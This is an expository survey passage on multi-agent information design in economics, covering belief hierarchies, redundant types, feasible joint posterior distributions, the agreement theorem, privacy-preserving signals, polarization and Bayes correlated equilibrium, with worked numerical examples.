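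Harsanyi's idea of a type is compact in this way. A type space lists each player's possible types and assigns each type a belief about the state and the other players' types. In a partition model, the cells are the types, and the formula above gives their beliefs. Conversely, a theorist can turn any finite type space with a common prior into signals by cutting each state's interval into one segment for each combination of types.

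Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that a single universal type space contains every coherent hierarchy, under conditions that a finite set of states satisfies. A hierarchy is coherent if its beliefs of different orders agree with each other and the agent is certain that everyone else's do too. Each hierarchy in the universal type space is equivalent to a belief about the state and the other players' hierarchies, so the sequence needs no further level. Heifetz and Samet (1998) proved in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* that a universal type space exists even without the topological assumptions in the original proof. However, Ely and Pęski (2006) point out in *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability* that some coherent hierarchies may then be missing from every type space.

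### Signals with the same beliefs and different equilibria

Belief hierarchies don't capture everything that matters about the agents' information, although the universal type space suggests they do. Ely and Pęski give a counterexample, and the signals β and ρ from the comparison of signals reproduce it exactly. The first player observes β, which shows whether x is below 0.5, and the second observes ρ, which reveals the state only when combined with β.

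Both players choose among a, b and c. In state L, they want to coordinate on a or on b, and in state R one should choose a and the other b. Action c is safe. Each player's payoffs are:

| | Other plays a | Other plays b | Other plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a | 1 in L, −10 in R | −10 in L, 1 in R | −10 |
| Play b | −10 in L, 1 in R | 1 in L, −10 in R | −10 |
| Play c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that neither player observes anything. If the other player chooses a or b, choosing a or b succeeds in one state and fails in the other, for an average payoff of (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5. If the other player chooses c, choosing a or b gives −10. So c is the best choice whatever the other player does, and each player gets 0.

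Now suppose the first player observes β and the second observes ρ. The first player chooses a if x is below 0.5 and b otherwise. The second chooses a after the first cell of ρ and b after the second. In state L, the first cell of ρ occurs exactly when x is below 0.5, so their actions match. In state R, it occurs exactly when x is at least 0.5, so their actions differ. Each player always gets 1. These strategies form an equilibrium. When x is below 0.5, the first player believes there are two equally likely cases: the state is L and the second player plays a, or the state is R and the second player plays b. Playing a gives her 1 in both cases, b gives −10 in both, and c gives 0. The same reasoning applies to the other three cells.

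In both versions, each player gives L a probability of 0.5, knows that the other does too, and so on, so the belief hierarchies are identical. *On redundant types and Bayesian formulation of incomplete information* (Liu, 2009) calls a type structure redundant if two types of one player represent the same hierarchy. The two cells of β are redundant, and so are the two cells of ρ, yet they change the outcome of the game from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

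Ely and Pęski stress that this differs from the familiar use of signals to coordinate, such as when two players condition their actions on the same coin toss. A coin unrelated to the state would not help here because, whatever it showed, the other player's action would be equally likely to suit either state, and a or b would still average −4.5 or worse. The signals β and ρ help because the pair is correlated with the state, even though neither signal is on its own.

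Redundancy also depends on what counts as uncertain. Liu shows that, under a mild condition, a redundant structure corresponds to a non-redundant one over a larger set of basic uncertainties. If the theorist adds "whether x is below 0.5" to the description of the state, the two cells of β lead to different first-order beliefs. Liu (2015), in *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information*, proves that any partition model separates uniquely into a non-redundant model and a correlating device from which no player learns anything individually. In the example, the non-redundant model has no signals, and β and ρ are the device.

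### Two repairs

A theorist who wants belief hierarchies to be sufficient can change how she predicts behavior. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated deletion of actions that are not a best reply to any conjecture about the others' remaining actions. *Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007) lets a player's conjecture link the other player's action to the state, even when no signal in the model accounts for the link.

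In their example, the first player can take a safe 0.6 or make a bet. The bet pays 1 if the other player chooses a in state L or b in state R, and 0 otherwise. The other player always gets 0. If neither has a signal and the other player's choice is independent of the state, the bet wins half the time, so the first player rejects it. Suppose instead that each player gets one of two signal realizations, equally likely in either state, so neither learns anything about the state from their own signal alone. The realizations match two thirds of the time in state L and one third in state R. If the first player conjectures that the other plays a after the realization that matches her own and b after the other one, the bet wins two thirds of the time and is worth taking.

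Under the looser definition, she may take the bet even without signals, since she may suspect that the other player's choice will suit the state. Dekel and colleagues prove that two types with the same hierarchy always have the same rationalizable actions under this definition. First-order beliefs determine which actions survive the first round of deletion, second-order beliefs determine which survive the second, and so on. However, the looser definition gives weaker predictions. In the game with actions a, b and c, all three survive for every type, so the theorist can no longer predict that uninformed players will choose c.

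Ely and Pęski instead keep the stricter definition and enlarge the hierarchy. Their hierarchy is built on what a player would believe about the state if she learned the other player's type. With the signals β and ρ, she would become certain of L or certain of R, with equal probability, whereas without signals her belief would stay at 0.5. The enlarged hierarchy therefore distinguishes the two structures. For two players, Ely and Pęski prove that two types have the same rationalizable actions in every game if and only if the types have the same enlarged hierarchy.

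### Designing a distribution of hierarchies

With one agent, a designer can induce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. In *On Information Design in Games*, Mathevet, Perego and Taneva (2020) extend this to several agents by letting the designer choose a distribution over profiles of belief hierarchies, one for each agent. They show that some information structure produces a given distribution if and only if it is consistent and Bayes-plausible. Consistency requires that every agent's hierarchy follow from conditioning the same joint distribution over states and profiles, so that the agents' beliefs could all come from a common prior. Bayes-plausibility requires first-order beliefs to average to the prior μ0. Checking this for one agent is enough, since a common prior gives all agents the same average.

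Both conditions are necessary because any set of signals determines a joint distribution of the state and the agents' cells. They are also sufficient when there are finitely many profiles. To construct the signals, we cut the intervals as in the splitting lemma, with profiles in place of posteriors, and form each of an agent's cells from the segments in which she has the same hierarchy. With a single agent, consistency holds automatically.

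Concavification also carries over to several agents. Mathevet and colleagues break each consistent distribution into minimal ones, which cannot be divided into smaller consistent parts. When the 0.7 source is paired with a copy, the distribution has two parts. In one, it is common knowledge that both agents believe L with probability 0.7, and in the other, it is common knowledge that both believe L with probability 0.3. The distributions from the independent and reversed pairings cannot be divided, since chains of overlapping cells connect everything. A designer can therefore find the best minimal distribution for each average belief and concavify the resulting payoffs. In effect, she sends a public signal that splits the prior and then private signals within each part.

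The approach is most useful when the designer can't count on the agents to play the equilibrium she prefers. If she can, she can simply recommend actions that the agents are willing to follow. Mathevet and colleagues apply the approach to an investment game, and a simple game of that kind shows what private signals can do. Two firms each gain 2.5 from investing in the good state, L, and lose 1 in the bad state. A firm that invests alone gets 1 less in either state, and staying out gives 0. With equally likely states and no information, investing yields 0.75 on average if the other firm invests and −0.25 if it doesn't. Both firms investing and both staying out are therefore equilibria, so a government that wants investment can't be sure of getting it.

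If both firms see the 0.7 source, they invest after l, since investing then pays 0.45 even if the other firm stays out. After r, investing pays 0.05 if the other firm invests and −0.95 if it doesn't, so they may both stay out. A public signal guarantees investment only when it produces a belief above 4/7, which can happen at most 87.5 percent of the time.

Suppose instead that only the first firm sees the source, and the second firm knows this. The first firm invests after l whatever the second does, so the second expects it to invest at least half the time and gains at least 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 by investing. Since the second firm always invests, the first gains 0.05 by investing after r as well. In the only equilibrium, both firms always invest. After r, the first firm invests even though its belief is only 0.3, because of what it knows about the second firm's beliefs.

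A designer who works only with belief hierarchies loses whatever redundant signals add, so she must either predict behaviour with a method that depends only on hierarchies or add a correlating device separately. For any one game, the hierarchies contain more detail than she needs. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, reports joint work with Olivier Gossner on interim correlated rationalizability. They construct a smaller type space by merging types in the universal one, and describe its structure with a finite automaton. They also show that, for any given game, a simple class of information structures with finitely many parameters is enough to generate every outcome distribution.

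*Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) shows that consistency with a common prior rules out very little about finitely many levels of belief at a single point. Take any point in a finite partition model where the agents' priors differ but give positive probability to the same points. For any N, some finite model with a common prior has a point at which the agents' knowledge and beliefs are the same up to order N. For example, two agents with a common prior can believe L with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, know each other's beliefs, and know that they know them, to any finite depth. Lipman's result covers beliefs at one point, though, and a designer also chooses how often each combination of beliefs occurs.

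## Which combinations of beliefs a group can hold

A common prior rules out few combinations of agents' beliefs, but it strongly restricts how often each combination can occur. Arieli and colleagues call a joint distribution of posteriors feasible if some information structure produces it. For one agent, every distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior is feasible, by the splitting lemma. With two agents, each agent's beliefs must still average to the prior, but this no longer guarantees that the joint distribution is feasible.

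Suppose the states L and R are equally likely, and a designer wants two agents' beliefs in L to be (0, 1) half the time and (1, 0) the other half. Each agent's beliefs average to 0.5, matching the prior. But the distribution is not feasible, because a correct belief of 0 requires the state to be R and a correct belief of 1 requires it to be L, so the two beliefs can never occur together.

### The agreement theorem

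Aumann's theorem is that agents' posteriors must be equal if they are common knowledge. Arieli and colleagues restate it in terms of distributions. Let x1 and x2 be the agents' beliefs in L, and let A1 and A2 be sets of beliefs such that x1 is in A1 exactly when x2 is in A2. Then the two agents' average beliefs are equal over the cases where x1 is in A1 and x2 is in A2.

Because Bayesian beliefs are well calibrated, agent 1's average belief over the cases where her belief is in A1 equals the frequency of L in those cases. The same is true of agent 2 and A2. Since these are the same cases, the two average beliefs are equal. If A1 and A2 contain one belief each, those two beliefs must be equal, as in Aumann's theorem.

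In most information structures, the two sets of cases only partly coincide. The quantitative version of the theorem limits how far the averages can then differ. Write P1(x) for the probability that agent 1 holds belief x, and P2(y) for the probability that agent 2 holds belief y. For any sets A1 and A2,

Σx∈A1 x P1(x) − Σy∈A2 y P2(y) ≤ Pr(x1 ∈ A1 and x2 ∉ A2).

The same inequality holds with the agents' roles exchanged. The proof subtracts the second sum from the first. The first sum is the probability that the state is L and x1 is in A1, and the second is the probability that the state is L and x2 is in A2. Cases that meet both descriptions cancel, which leaves the probability that the state is L and only x1 is in its set, minus the probability that the state is L and only x2 is in its set. This difference is at most the probability that only x1 is in its set. If x1 is in A1 exactly when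 x2 is in A2, that probability is zero and the agreement theorem follows.

A joint distribution for two agents and two states is feasible if and only if these inequalities hold for every choice of A1 and A2. Arieli and colleagues show that this condition is equivalent to one that Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera found in 1995 in work on combining experts' forecasts.

With finitely many beliefs, the argument for sufficiency is a shipping problem. A theorist starts with a table that has a row for each belief of agent 1, a column for each belief of agent 2, and the probability of each pair in the entries. To build the signals, the theorist must divide each entry between state L and state R so that L gets a fraction x of the probability in the row for belief x and a fraction y of the probability in the column for belief y. Each row therefore has a fixed amount of L-probability to ship, each column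 has a fixed amount to receive, and no entry can carry more than its own probability. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, this is possible unless the rows in some set A1 have more to ship than the combined amount that the columns in some set A2 can receive and the entries from A1 to the other columns can carry. The inequality rules this out. The theorist then uses the divided table to cut the intervals for L and R as in the splitting lemma.

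### How far two agents can disagree

Suppose the prior is 0.5 and each agent's belief is always r or 1 − r, with r above 0.5. Let c be the probability that the agents hold the same belief. Setting A1 = {r} and A2 = {1 − r} in the inequality shows that both hold belief r with probability at least r/2 − (1 − r)/2 = r − 1/2. The same bound holds for belief 1 − r, so c is at least 2r − 1. This is because one agent must favour the wrong state whenever they disagree, and each agent does so with probability 1 − r, so they disagree with probability at most 2(1 − r).

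If each agent is right with probability r, the probability c that they agree can take any value from 2r − 1 to 1. To reach the values in between, a designer can toss a coin that neither agent sees, with a bias chosen to give the desired c, and use the result to decide whether agent 2 gets a copy of agent 1's reading or a reading from the reversed signal. In the earlier example of two 0.7 sources, c is 1 for the copy, 0.58 for the conditionally independent signal, and 0.4, the minimum, for the reversed signal. If both agents are right 95 percent of the time, they must agree at least 90 percent of the time.

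Agents can also hold more than two beliefs. Arieli and colleagues find that with a prior of 0.5, the covariance between the two agents' beliefs is never below −1/32. To see why, let z be 1 in state L and 0 in state R, so that its variance is 1/4. Because each agent's belief is the average of z given what she has seen, the covariance of xi with z equals the variance of xi. Expanding the variance of x1 + x2 − z/2 and canceling terms leaves

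2 Cov(x1, x2) + 1/16,

which cannot be negative, since it is a variance.

The reversed pair of 0.7 sources has a covariance of only −0.008. The following structure reaches −1/32:

| State | Agent 1's belief in L | Agent 2's belief in L | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0.25 | 1/8 |
| L | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3/8 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3/8 |
| R | 0 | 0.75 | 1/8 |

Here agent 2 has a source with accuracy 0.75, and agent 1 learns the state exactly when that source is wrong.

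### Betting against a group

For more than two agents, Arieli and colleagues characterize feasible distributions by imagining a mediator who trades tickets with the agents. Each ticket pays 1 if the state is L and nothing otherwise. The mediator knows every agent's belief but not the state. For each agent i she has a rule ai(x), the number of tickets the agent buys when his belief is x. A negative number means that he sells. Each agent trades at a price equal to his belief that the state is L, so he expects to break even and is willing to trade.

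The mediator collects Σi ai(xi) xi. She then owes Σi ai(xi) if the state is L and nothing if it is R, so she never pays more than the larger of these two amounts. Suppose that for some rules she collects more on average than this maximum. She would then make a profit on average whatever the link between the state and the beliefs. But if the beliefs come from Bayesian updating on a common prior, every agent really does break even on average, and so does she. A feasible distribution must therefore satisfy

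E[Σi ai(xi) xi] ≤ E[max(0, Σi ai(xi))]

for all rules ai. The theorem is that any distribution satisfying this for all continuous rules is feasible. With finitely many beliefs, the proof uses a separating plane, as in the last step of Blackwell's theorem. If no division of the probabilities between L and R gives every agent the right beliefs, then some plane separates the required totals from the achievable ones, and its coefficients are rules that earn the mediator a profit.

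In the impossible distribution with beliefs (0, 1) and (1, 0), the mediator buys a ticket for 0 from the agent who is certain of R and sells it for 1 to the agent who is certain of L. The two-agent inequality comes from a similar trade, in which agent 1 buys a ticket when her belief is in A1 and agent 2 sells one when his belief is in A2.

Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, derives both directions of the theorem from classical no-trade results when the agents have finitely many beliefs, and extends it to more than two states. With more states, each state has its own ticket, and the mediator compares what she collects with the most she could owe in any state.

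The agents may also care about different events. Lang (2023), in *A Belief-Based Characterization of Reduced-Form Auctions*, considers card players who each judge their own chance of winning a game with exactly one winner. For any choice of a set of beliefs for each player, the probability that the winner's belief lies in his own set cannot exceed the probability that at least one player's belief lies in his set. Lang proves that these inequalities, together with the requirement that the players' average beliefs sum to 1, characterize the feasible distributions for any number of players. They limit how often the players can all be optimistic at once, whereas agents who judge the same event are limited in how often they can disagree. If all the players' beliefs are common knowledge, they must sum to 1.

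### Beliefs that reveal nothing about each other

A designer may want each agent to learn about the state without learning anything about the others' beliefs. The agents' beliefs must then be statistically independent. This differs from independence given the state, under which an agent who receives an informative signal also learns something about what the others have seen.

Two agents can hold independent beliefs that are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Draw x1 and x2 independently and let the state be L when x1 + x2 is above 1. An agent who sees x1 = 0.8 knows that the state is L if x2 is above 0.2, which has probability 0.8. Her observation is therefore also her posterior. (These signals have infinitely many realizations, so they are outside the finite definition used so far.)

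Three agents cannot hold independent beliefs that are each uniform on [0, 1]. Suppose a mediator trades tickets that pay 1 if the event happens. She lets an agent with belief x buy x − 0.5 tickets at price x, or sell them if the number is negative. She collects 1/12 on average from each agent. With two agents, she collects 1/6 on average, and the most she could owe also averages 1/6, so she isn't guaranteed a profit. With three agents, she collects 1/4 on average, but the most she could owe averages only 13/64, or about 0.20. She would then profit on average, which is impossible because each agent trades at a fair price given their belief.

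For two agents and two states, He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2021), in *Private Private Information*, give a complete test. Let F(x) be the probability that agent 1's belief is at most x, and let F⁻¹ be its inverse, the belief below which a given fraction of the distribution lies. The conjugate distribution is

F̂(x) = 1 − F⁻¹(1 − x).

Two agents can hold independent beliefs with given distributions if and only if agent 2's distribution is the conjugate of agent 1's or a mean-preserving contraction of that conjugate. Arieli and colleagues had settled only the case where the states are equally likely and both agents have the same symmetric distribution.

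If agent 1 has the 0.7 source, the conjugate distribution puts probability 0.3 on a belief of 0, 0.4 on 0.5, and 0.3 on 1. A designer can therefore reveal the state to agent 2 in 60 percent of cases without telling him anything about agent 1's reading. She reveals the state whenever the reading is wrong and in three sevenths of the cases in which it is right, so each message is equally likely under reading l and reading r. If a recommender treats a job applicant's age as the secret reading and the applicant's qualification as the state, the same method produces the most informative reference that reveals nothing about age. With two states, this message is Blackwell more informative than every other message that keeps the secret. With three or more, there can be several optimal messages that Blackwell's order does not rank, and the best choice may depend on the employer's decision problem.

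Privacy also limits how much the group as a whole can know. He et al. show that with two states and independent beliefs, the variances of the agents' beliefs sum to at most μ0(L)μ0(R), the variance of the state. Three uniform beliefs meet this bound exactly, since 3 × 1/12 = 1/4, yet they are infeasible, so the bound is necessary but not sufficient. With more than two agents, the exact condition involves subsets of a unit cube that are uniquely determined by their projections, and there is no known simple test for such sets.

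The problem is easier if the agents are interchangeable. In *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli and Babichenko (2022) consider only how many agents hold each belief, not which ones. Suppose the prior probability of state L is 0.5 and every agent's posterior belief in L is 0.25 or 0.75. Each agent then holds the higher belief with probability 0.75 in state L and 0.25 in state R, so on average three quarters of the population hold it in L and one quarter in R. A distribution of the fraction holding the higher belief is feasible if and only if it is a mean-preserving spread of the distribution that puts equal probability on 1/4 and 3/4.

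With nine agents, for example, the number who hold the higher belief can be uniformly distributed from 0 to 9 but not from 1 to 8. The upper half of the 1-to-8 distribution, 5 to 8, averages 6.5 agents, or 72 percent of the population, which is less than the 75 percent that state L requires. When the condition holds, the designer draws the number of agents from a distribution that depends on the state, then picks that many agents at random to receive the higher belief. The general version covers any finite number of states and beliefs and does not become more complex as the population grows.

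We can also use this test to answer the question about independent beliefs when all agents have sources with the same accuracy r and two equally likely readings. The number of agents with the higher belief must then have the same distribution as the number of heads in one fair coin toss per agent, so r cannot exceed the average fraction of heads in the upper half of that distribution. The limit is 0.75 for three agents, about 0.69 for five and 0.54 for 101. With an odd number of agents, the designer reaches the limit by giving each agent an independent fair coin toss and letting the state match the majority.

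### Designing for polarization

If the agents have the same prior, a public signal leaves them with the same belief, so a designer who wants to polarize them must inform them privately. Suppose she wants to maximize the average of (x1 − x2)², where x1 and x2 are the agents' beliefs and the prior is 0.5. If z is the state, the variance of z − x1 − x2 equals 1/4 minus this average, so the average cannot exceed 1/4. She reaches this bound by revealing the state to one agent and telling the other nothing, which keeps their beliefs 0.5 apart.

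Arieli and Babichenko extend this result to any even number of agents and any finite number of states, measuring polarization by the variance of beliefs across the population. Expected polarization is highest when half the population learns the state and the rest learn nothing. The proof is short for two equally likely states. If m is the population's average belief, the expected variance of beliefs equals 1/16 minus the variance of m − z/2, so it is highest when the average belief is always halfway between the prior and the truth.

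The answer changes if the designer mainly values extreme disagreement. Suppose she maximizes the average of |x1 − x2|¹⁰. Informing only one agent gives 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. With a reversed pair of sources of accuracy 0.95, the agents agree 90 percent of the time and otherwise hold beliefs 0.9 apart, so the average is 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.035. *Coherent distributions on the square* (2023) proves that for a large power α, the highest possible average over all priors is close to 2/(eα). This maximum falls in proportion to 1/α, while the average from informing one agent at a prior of 0.5 halves each time α rises by one.

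All of these limits depend on the common prior. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that when two agents start with different priors over several issues, a single public signal can lower one agent's beliefs on every issue and raise the other's.

### Why some designs need infinitely many posteriors

When each agent's action depends only on her belief about the state, a designer's expected payoff is linear in the joint distribution of posteriors. So some optimal distribution is extreme, meaning it is not a mixture of two other feasible distributions. With two states, an extreme distribution has at most two posteriors if there is one agent, but can have infinitely many if there are two.

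The beliefs in the covariance example above form a chain. Agent 1 is certain of L when agent 2's belief is 0.25. Agent 2 also holds a belief of 0.25 in state R, when agent 1's belief is 0.5. Agent 1 also holds a belief of 0.5 in state L, when agent 2's belief is 0.75. The chain ends at agent 1's belief of 0, which can occur only in state R and so needs no cases in state L to balance it.

A designer can also build a chain that never stops. Suppose agent 1 is sometimes certain of L while agent 2's belief is 0.7. For 0.7 to be correct, agent 2 must also hold it in state R, with three sevenths as much probability. Agent 1's belief in those cases is 0.3, so she must also hold it in state L, again with three sevenths as much probability. In these new L cases, agent 2 holds a belief slightly above 0.7. Agent 1 holds one slightly below 0.3 in the next step, and so on, with a new belief at each step.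 Each link has less than half the probability of the one before, so the total is finite and the designer can rescale it to one. The probability of the first link determines all the others, so the distribution is extreme. For some payoff functions, a distribution of this kind is the only optimum.

Arieli and colleagues asked whether an extreme distribution could give no single pair of beliefs positive probability. Cichomski and Osękowski (2023), in *On the existence of extreme coherent distributions with no atoms*, construct such a distribution. In state L, both agents hold the same belief x, which ranges over an interval from 0 to some r below 1. In state R, agent 1's belief is x and agent 2's is twice the smaller of x and r − x. Repeatedly applying this rule takes almost every starting belief through the whole interval, so the chain never closes. A complete characterization of extreme distributions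 for two agents exists, but Cichomski and Osękowski note that it has not led to a criterion that is easy to check.

Some objectives need less complex structures. In He and colleagues' setting, with independent beliefs and two states, a designer who maximizes the sum of two agents' payoffs needs at most two posteriors for one agent and three for the other. Suppose the states are equally likely and each agent gains 1 for guessing the state correctly and loses 1 for a wrong guess. Revealing the state to only one agent gives a total of 1. The best structure gives each agent a belief of about 0.71 in the same state with probability 0.71 and a belief of 0 otherwise, for a total of about 1.17.

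### Beliefs within each state

The joint distribution of beliefs does not determine how the beliefs are related to the state. The pair of 0.7 sources that is reversed in state L and copied in state R disagrees 30 percent of the time overall. A different pair, which disagrees 30 percent of the time in each state, has the same joint distribution of beliefs. If the agents pooled their readings, they would sometimes learn the state from the first pair but never from the second.

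*Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2024) shows that the question becomes much simpler when one describes beliefs separately for each state. For any finite number of states and agents, a collection of joint belief distributions, one for each state, is feasible if and only if each agent's own beliefs would be feasible if she were the only agent. If this condition holds, the designer can correlate the agents' beliefs within each state in any way.

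The proof uses only the fact that rearranging an agent's realizations within a state leaves her likelihoods, and so her posteriors, unchanged. In the example with beliefs r and 1 − r, each agent must hold belief r with probability r in state L, so both must hold it at the same time with probability at least 2r − 1. The same argument applies to belief 1 − r in state R. These requirements on each agent separately are the only limit on disagreement.

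A designer who cares about the state and the agents' first-order beliefs can thus work in two steps. She first chooses a distribution of posteriors for each agent, and then finds the best way to match the agents' beliefs within each state. The second step is an optimal transport problem, a well-studied type of problem that includes finding the cheapest way to ship goods from factories with fixed output to shops with fixed demand. She must still take the second step into account when choosing the distributions in the first.

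In one of their examples, a manager oversees two workers on a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is bad, her payoff is the higher of the two workers' beliefs that it is good, so she wants at least one of them to stay optimistic. If it is good, her payoff is zero. With public signals, the workers share a belief q, and her expected payoff is the average of q(1 − q). Her best option is then to say nothing, which gives her 1/4. With private signals, she can send both workers a "good" message when the project is good. When it is bad, she sends that message to one worker, chosen at random, and tells the other the truth. A worker who gets the "good" message believes that the project is good with probability 2/3. One worker always gets it when the project is bad, so her expected payoff rises to 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

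## Signals that guide actions in games

The manager in the last example cared about her workers' beliefs, but neither worker cared what the other did. In most games, each agent's best action depends on the others' actions, so a designer has to consider what each agent expects the others to do. She could track whole belief hierarchies, but working directly with actions is usually easier.

### Basic games, decision rules and obedience

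Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, divide a game of incomplete information into two parts. The basic game consists of the agents, their available actions, the prior μ0 and a payoff ui(a, ω) for each agent i, which depends on the list a of everyone's actions and on the state ω. The information structure consists of the agents' signals. A theorist can therefore hold the payoffs fixed and study what changes when the agents learn more. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each agent's action after every cell maximizes her expected payoff, given how the others respond to their cells.

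Suppose the agents already have their own signals, and let t be the list of cells they observe, one for each agent. The likelihood p(t | ω) is the length of the overlap of those cells in state ω. A designer adds to this information by recommending actions. Her decision rule σ gives the probability σ(a | t, ω) that she recommends the list of actions a when the agents observe t in state ω. Each agent sees only the action recommended to her.

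The rule satisfies obedience if no agent can gain by replacing a recommended action with another one. For every agent i, reading ti, recommendation ai and alternative a′i,

Σ μ0(ω) p(t | ω) σ(a | t, ω) [ui(a, ω) − ui(a′i, a−i, ω)] ≥ 0,

where a−i lists the other agents' actions and the sum runs over the states, the others' readings and the others' actions. The bracket is what agent i gains by following the recommendation. The weight in front of it is the joint probability of the state, the readings and the recommendations. Dividing every weight by the probability of ti and ai would turn them into her posterior beliefs, but this doesn't change the sign of the sum.

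A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a decision rule that satisfies obedience. The designer's recommendations must be able to depend on the state and the agents' signals, but she doesn't have to know either herself, just as a doctor can choose a diagnostic test without knowing what the patient has.

### Why recommendations are enough

If a designer can choose any signals, she can bring about a decision rule in some Bayes–Nash equilibrium if and only if the rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

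Suppose first that the designer gives the agents arbitrary extra signals and that they play some equilibrium. If an agent chooses at random after some cell, the designer can split that cell in proportion to the probabilities of her choices and let each piece determine one action, so we can assume that each cell leads to one action. For each agent and each of her own readings, the designer then merges all the extra cells that lead to the same action and labels the merged cell with that action. If everyone follows the labels, each combination of state, readings and actions occurs as often as before. An agent's gain from following her label, compared with any alternative, is the sum of her gains in the original cells. None of those gains was negative, because she was playing an equilibrium, so the sum isn't negative either and the labels satisfy obedience.

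Conversely, suppose a rule satisfies obedience. The designer can cut the overlaps of the agents' cells as in the splitting lemma, with one segment for each list of actions, in the proportions σ(a | t, ω). Each agent's new cells then correspond to her recommended actions, and the obedience inequality implies that following the recommendations is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

The designer's problem is now a linear program, because the obedience inequalities and her expected payoff are both linear in the unknown probabilities σ(a | t, ω). She can therefore solve it without concavification.

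With only one state, the rule becomes a single probability distribution over lists of actions, and obedience becomes the definition of correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974. Suppose two firms can each hold their price or cut it. Each earns 6 if both hold and nothing if both cut. If only one cuts, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. A designer recommends that both hold with probability q, and otherwise that one firm, chosen at random, cut while the other holds. A firm told to cut knows that the other is holding, so it obeys, because 7 is better than 6. A firm told to hold would gain 1 by cutting if the other is also holding and lose 2 if the other is cutting, so it obeys if q ≤ 1/2. At q = 1/2, each firm earns 5.25 on average. Without the recommendations, no equilibrium gives the two firms an average of more than about 4.67.

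*Information Design in Multi-stage Games* extends Bayes correlated equilibrium to games with several stages, in which the designer recommends actions stage by stage.

### Two firms and a public or private signal

Bergemann and Morris add a second firm to the investment problem. Investing still pays 0.55 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, and the two states are equally likely. Each firm also gets an extra payoff ε if both invest, which is positive if the firms benefit from each other's projects and negative if they compete for the same customers. The government wants to maximize the average number of firms that invest.

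Under the best rule, both firms always invest in the good state. Let p be the probability that each firm invests in the bad state, and r the probability that both do. A firm with the recommendation to invest obeys if

½(0.55 + ε) − ½p + ½rε ≥ 0, which means p ≤ 0.55 + ε + rε.

The government therefore wants r to be as large as possible if ε is positive and as small as possible if ε is negative. The overlap r is at most p and at least the larger of 2p − 1 and 0.

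If ε = 0.05, the government sets r = p, which gives p = 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. It sends both firms the same signal, in which the cell "invest" is good × [0, 1] ∪ bad × [0, 0.63]. Because the signal is public, a firm that decides to invest knows that the other will too.

If ε = −0.05, the government sets r = 0 and p = 0.5. The firms now have different cells for "invest":

firm 1: good × [0, 1] ∪ bad × [0, 0.5]

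firm 2: good × [0, 1] ∪ bad × (0.5, 1].

In the bad state, exactly one of the two firms invests. The signals are private, and a firm that invests does not know whether the other is investing.

The table gives the highest probability p that the government can achieve with each kind of signal.

| Extra payoff ε | Public signal | Private signals with the least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.632 | 0.611 |
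| 0 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| −0.05 | 0.476 | 0.500 |

For a general gain x in the good state and a negative ε, Bergemann and Morris give the solution as p = x + ε and r = 0, where p is the probability that each firm invests in the bad state and r is the probability that both do. This holds when x is above ½ and |ε| is at least x − ½, but they state the second condition as |ε| at most x − ½. Under their solution, the probability that neither firm invests in the bad state is 1 − 2(x + ε), which is negative if |ε| is less than x − ½. The case x = 0.55 and ε = −0.05 is on the boundary, so it meets both versions of the condition. With ε = −0.02, their formula gives p = 0.53, but if each firm invests 53 percent of the time, both must invest at least 6 percent of the time. The best rule then has r = 2p − 1 and p = x/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.529. Private signals are still best, but the firms sometimes invest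 together in the bad state.

The government in this example coordinates the firms, or keeps them apart, only to make them more willing to invest. A government that wants at least one firm to invest also cares about the correlation between their actions. With ε = 0, it can recommend investment to both firms in the good state and to one firm, chosen at random, in the bad state. A firm told to invest believes the state is good with probability 2/3, above its threshold of 0.645, so it invests. At least one firm therefore always invests, whereas with a public signal the probability of this is at most 0.775.

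When there are several agents rather than one, a designer may hide information even if she wants only what is best for them. Suppose that ε = 0.05 and that each firm also gains z whenever the other invests, whatever it does itself. This gain doesn't change either firm's decision, since neither controls whether the other invests. But a joint investment in the bad state now pays each firm −0.95 + z. If z is above 0.95, a government that maximizes the firms' total profit will conceal some bad news from them.

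### Agents who already know something

When agents have information of their own, obedience has to hold separately after each reading of their source, so the designer can achieve less. A government that wants investment gets it less often from a firm with an accurate source, as in the one-firm problem. A designer who wants to discourage investment is also limited, since Bergemann and Morris show that a firm whose own source has accuracy q invests in the good state with probability at least q − (1 − q)/0.55, whatever else it learns. For q = 0.9, this is about 0.72. A firm with no information of its own could be kept from investing altogether.

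These limits assume that the designer's recommendation can depend on the firm's reading. If the firm has the 0.7 source and its reading is private, the highest probability of investment falls from about 0.73 to about 0.62. The government then has to persuade even a firm with a bad reading, so its best signal recommends investment in only 24 percent of bad cases.

The government could also ask the firm for its reading and adapt the recommendation to the answer. The firm must then not gain by lying, disobeying or doing both. Bergemann and Morris show that with one firm, two states and two actions, asking gains the government nothing. Asking can help if the firm has a third option, such as a small investment. Without asking, the government must issue a separate recommendation for each possible reading, and the firm sees all of them. A firm with a good reading might see that the recommendation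 for a bad reading was to stay out, and therefore invest only a little. If the firm had reported its reading, it would have seen only the recommendation for that reading.

### Comparing information in games

For one agent, Blackwell's theorem gives the condition under which one source is better than another. Bergemann and Morris call the corresponding condition for several agents individual sufficiency. Information structure A is individually sufficient for B if the two can be combined so that an agent who knows her reading in A learns nothing new about the state or the others' readings from also seeing her reading in B. This holds if and only if, in every basic game, every outcome of a Bayes correlated equilibrium under A is also one under B. Better information in this sense only adds obedience constraints. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) extends the result and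 uses it to compare information structures only by the behavior they allow.

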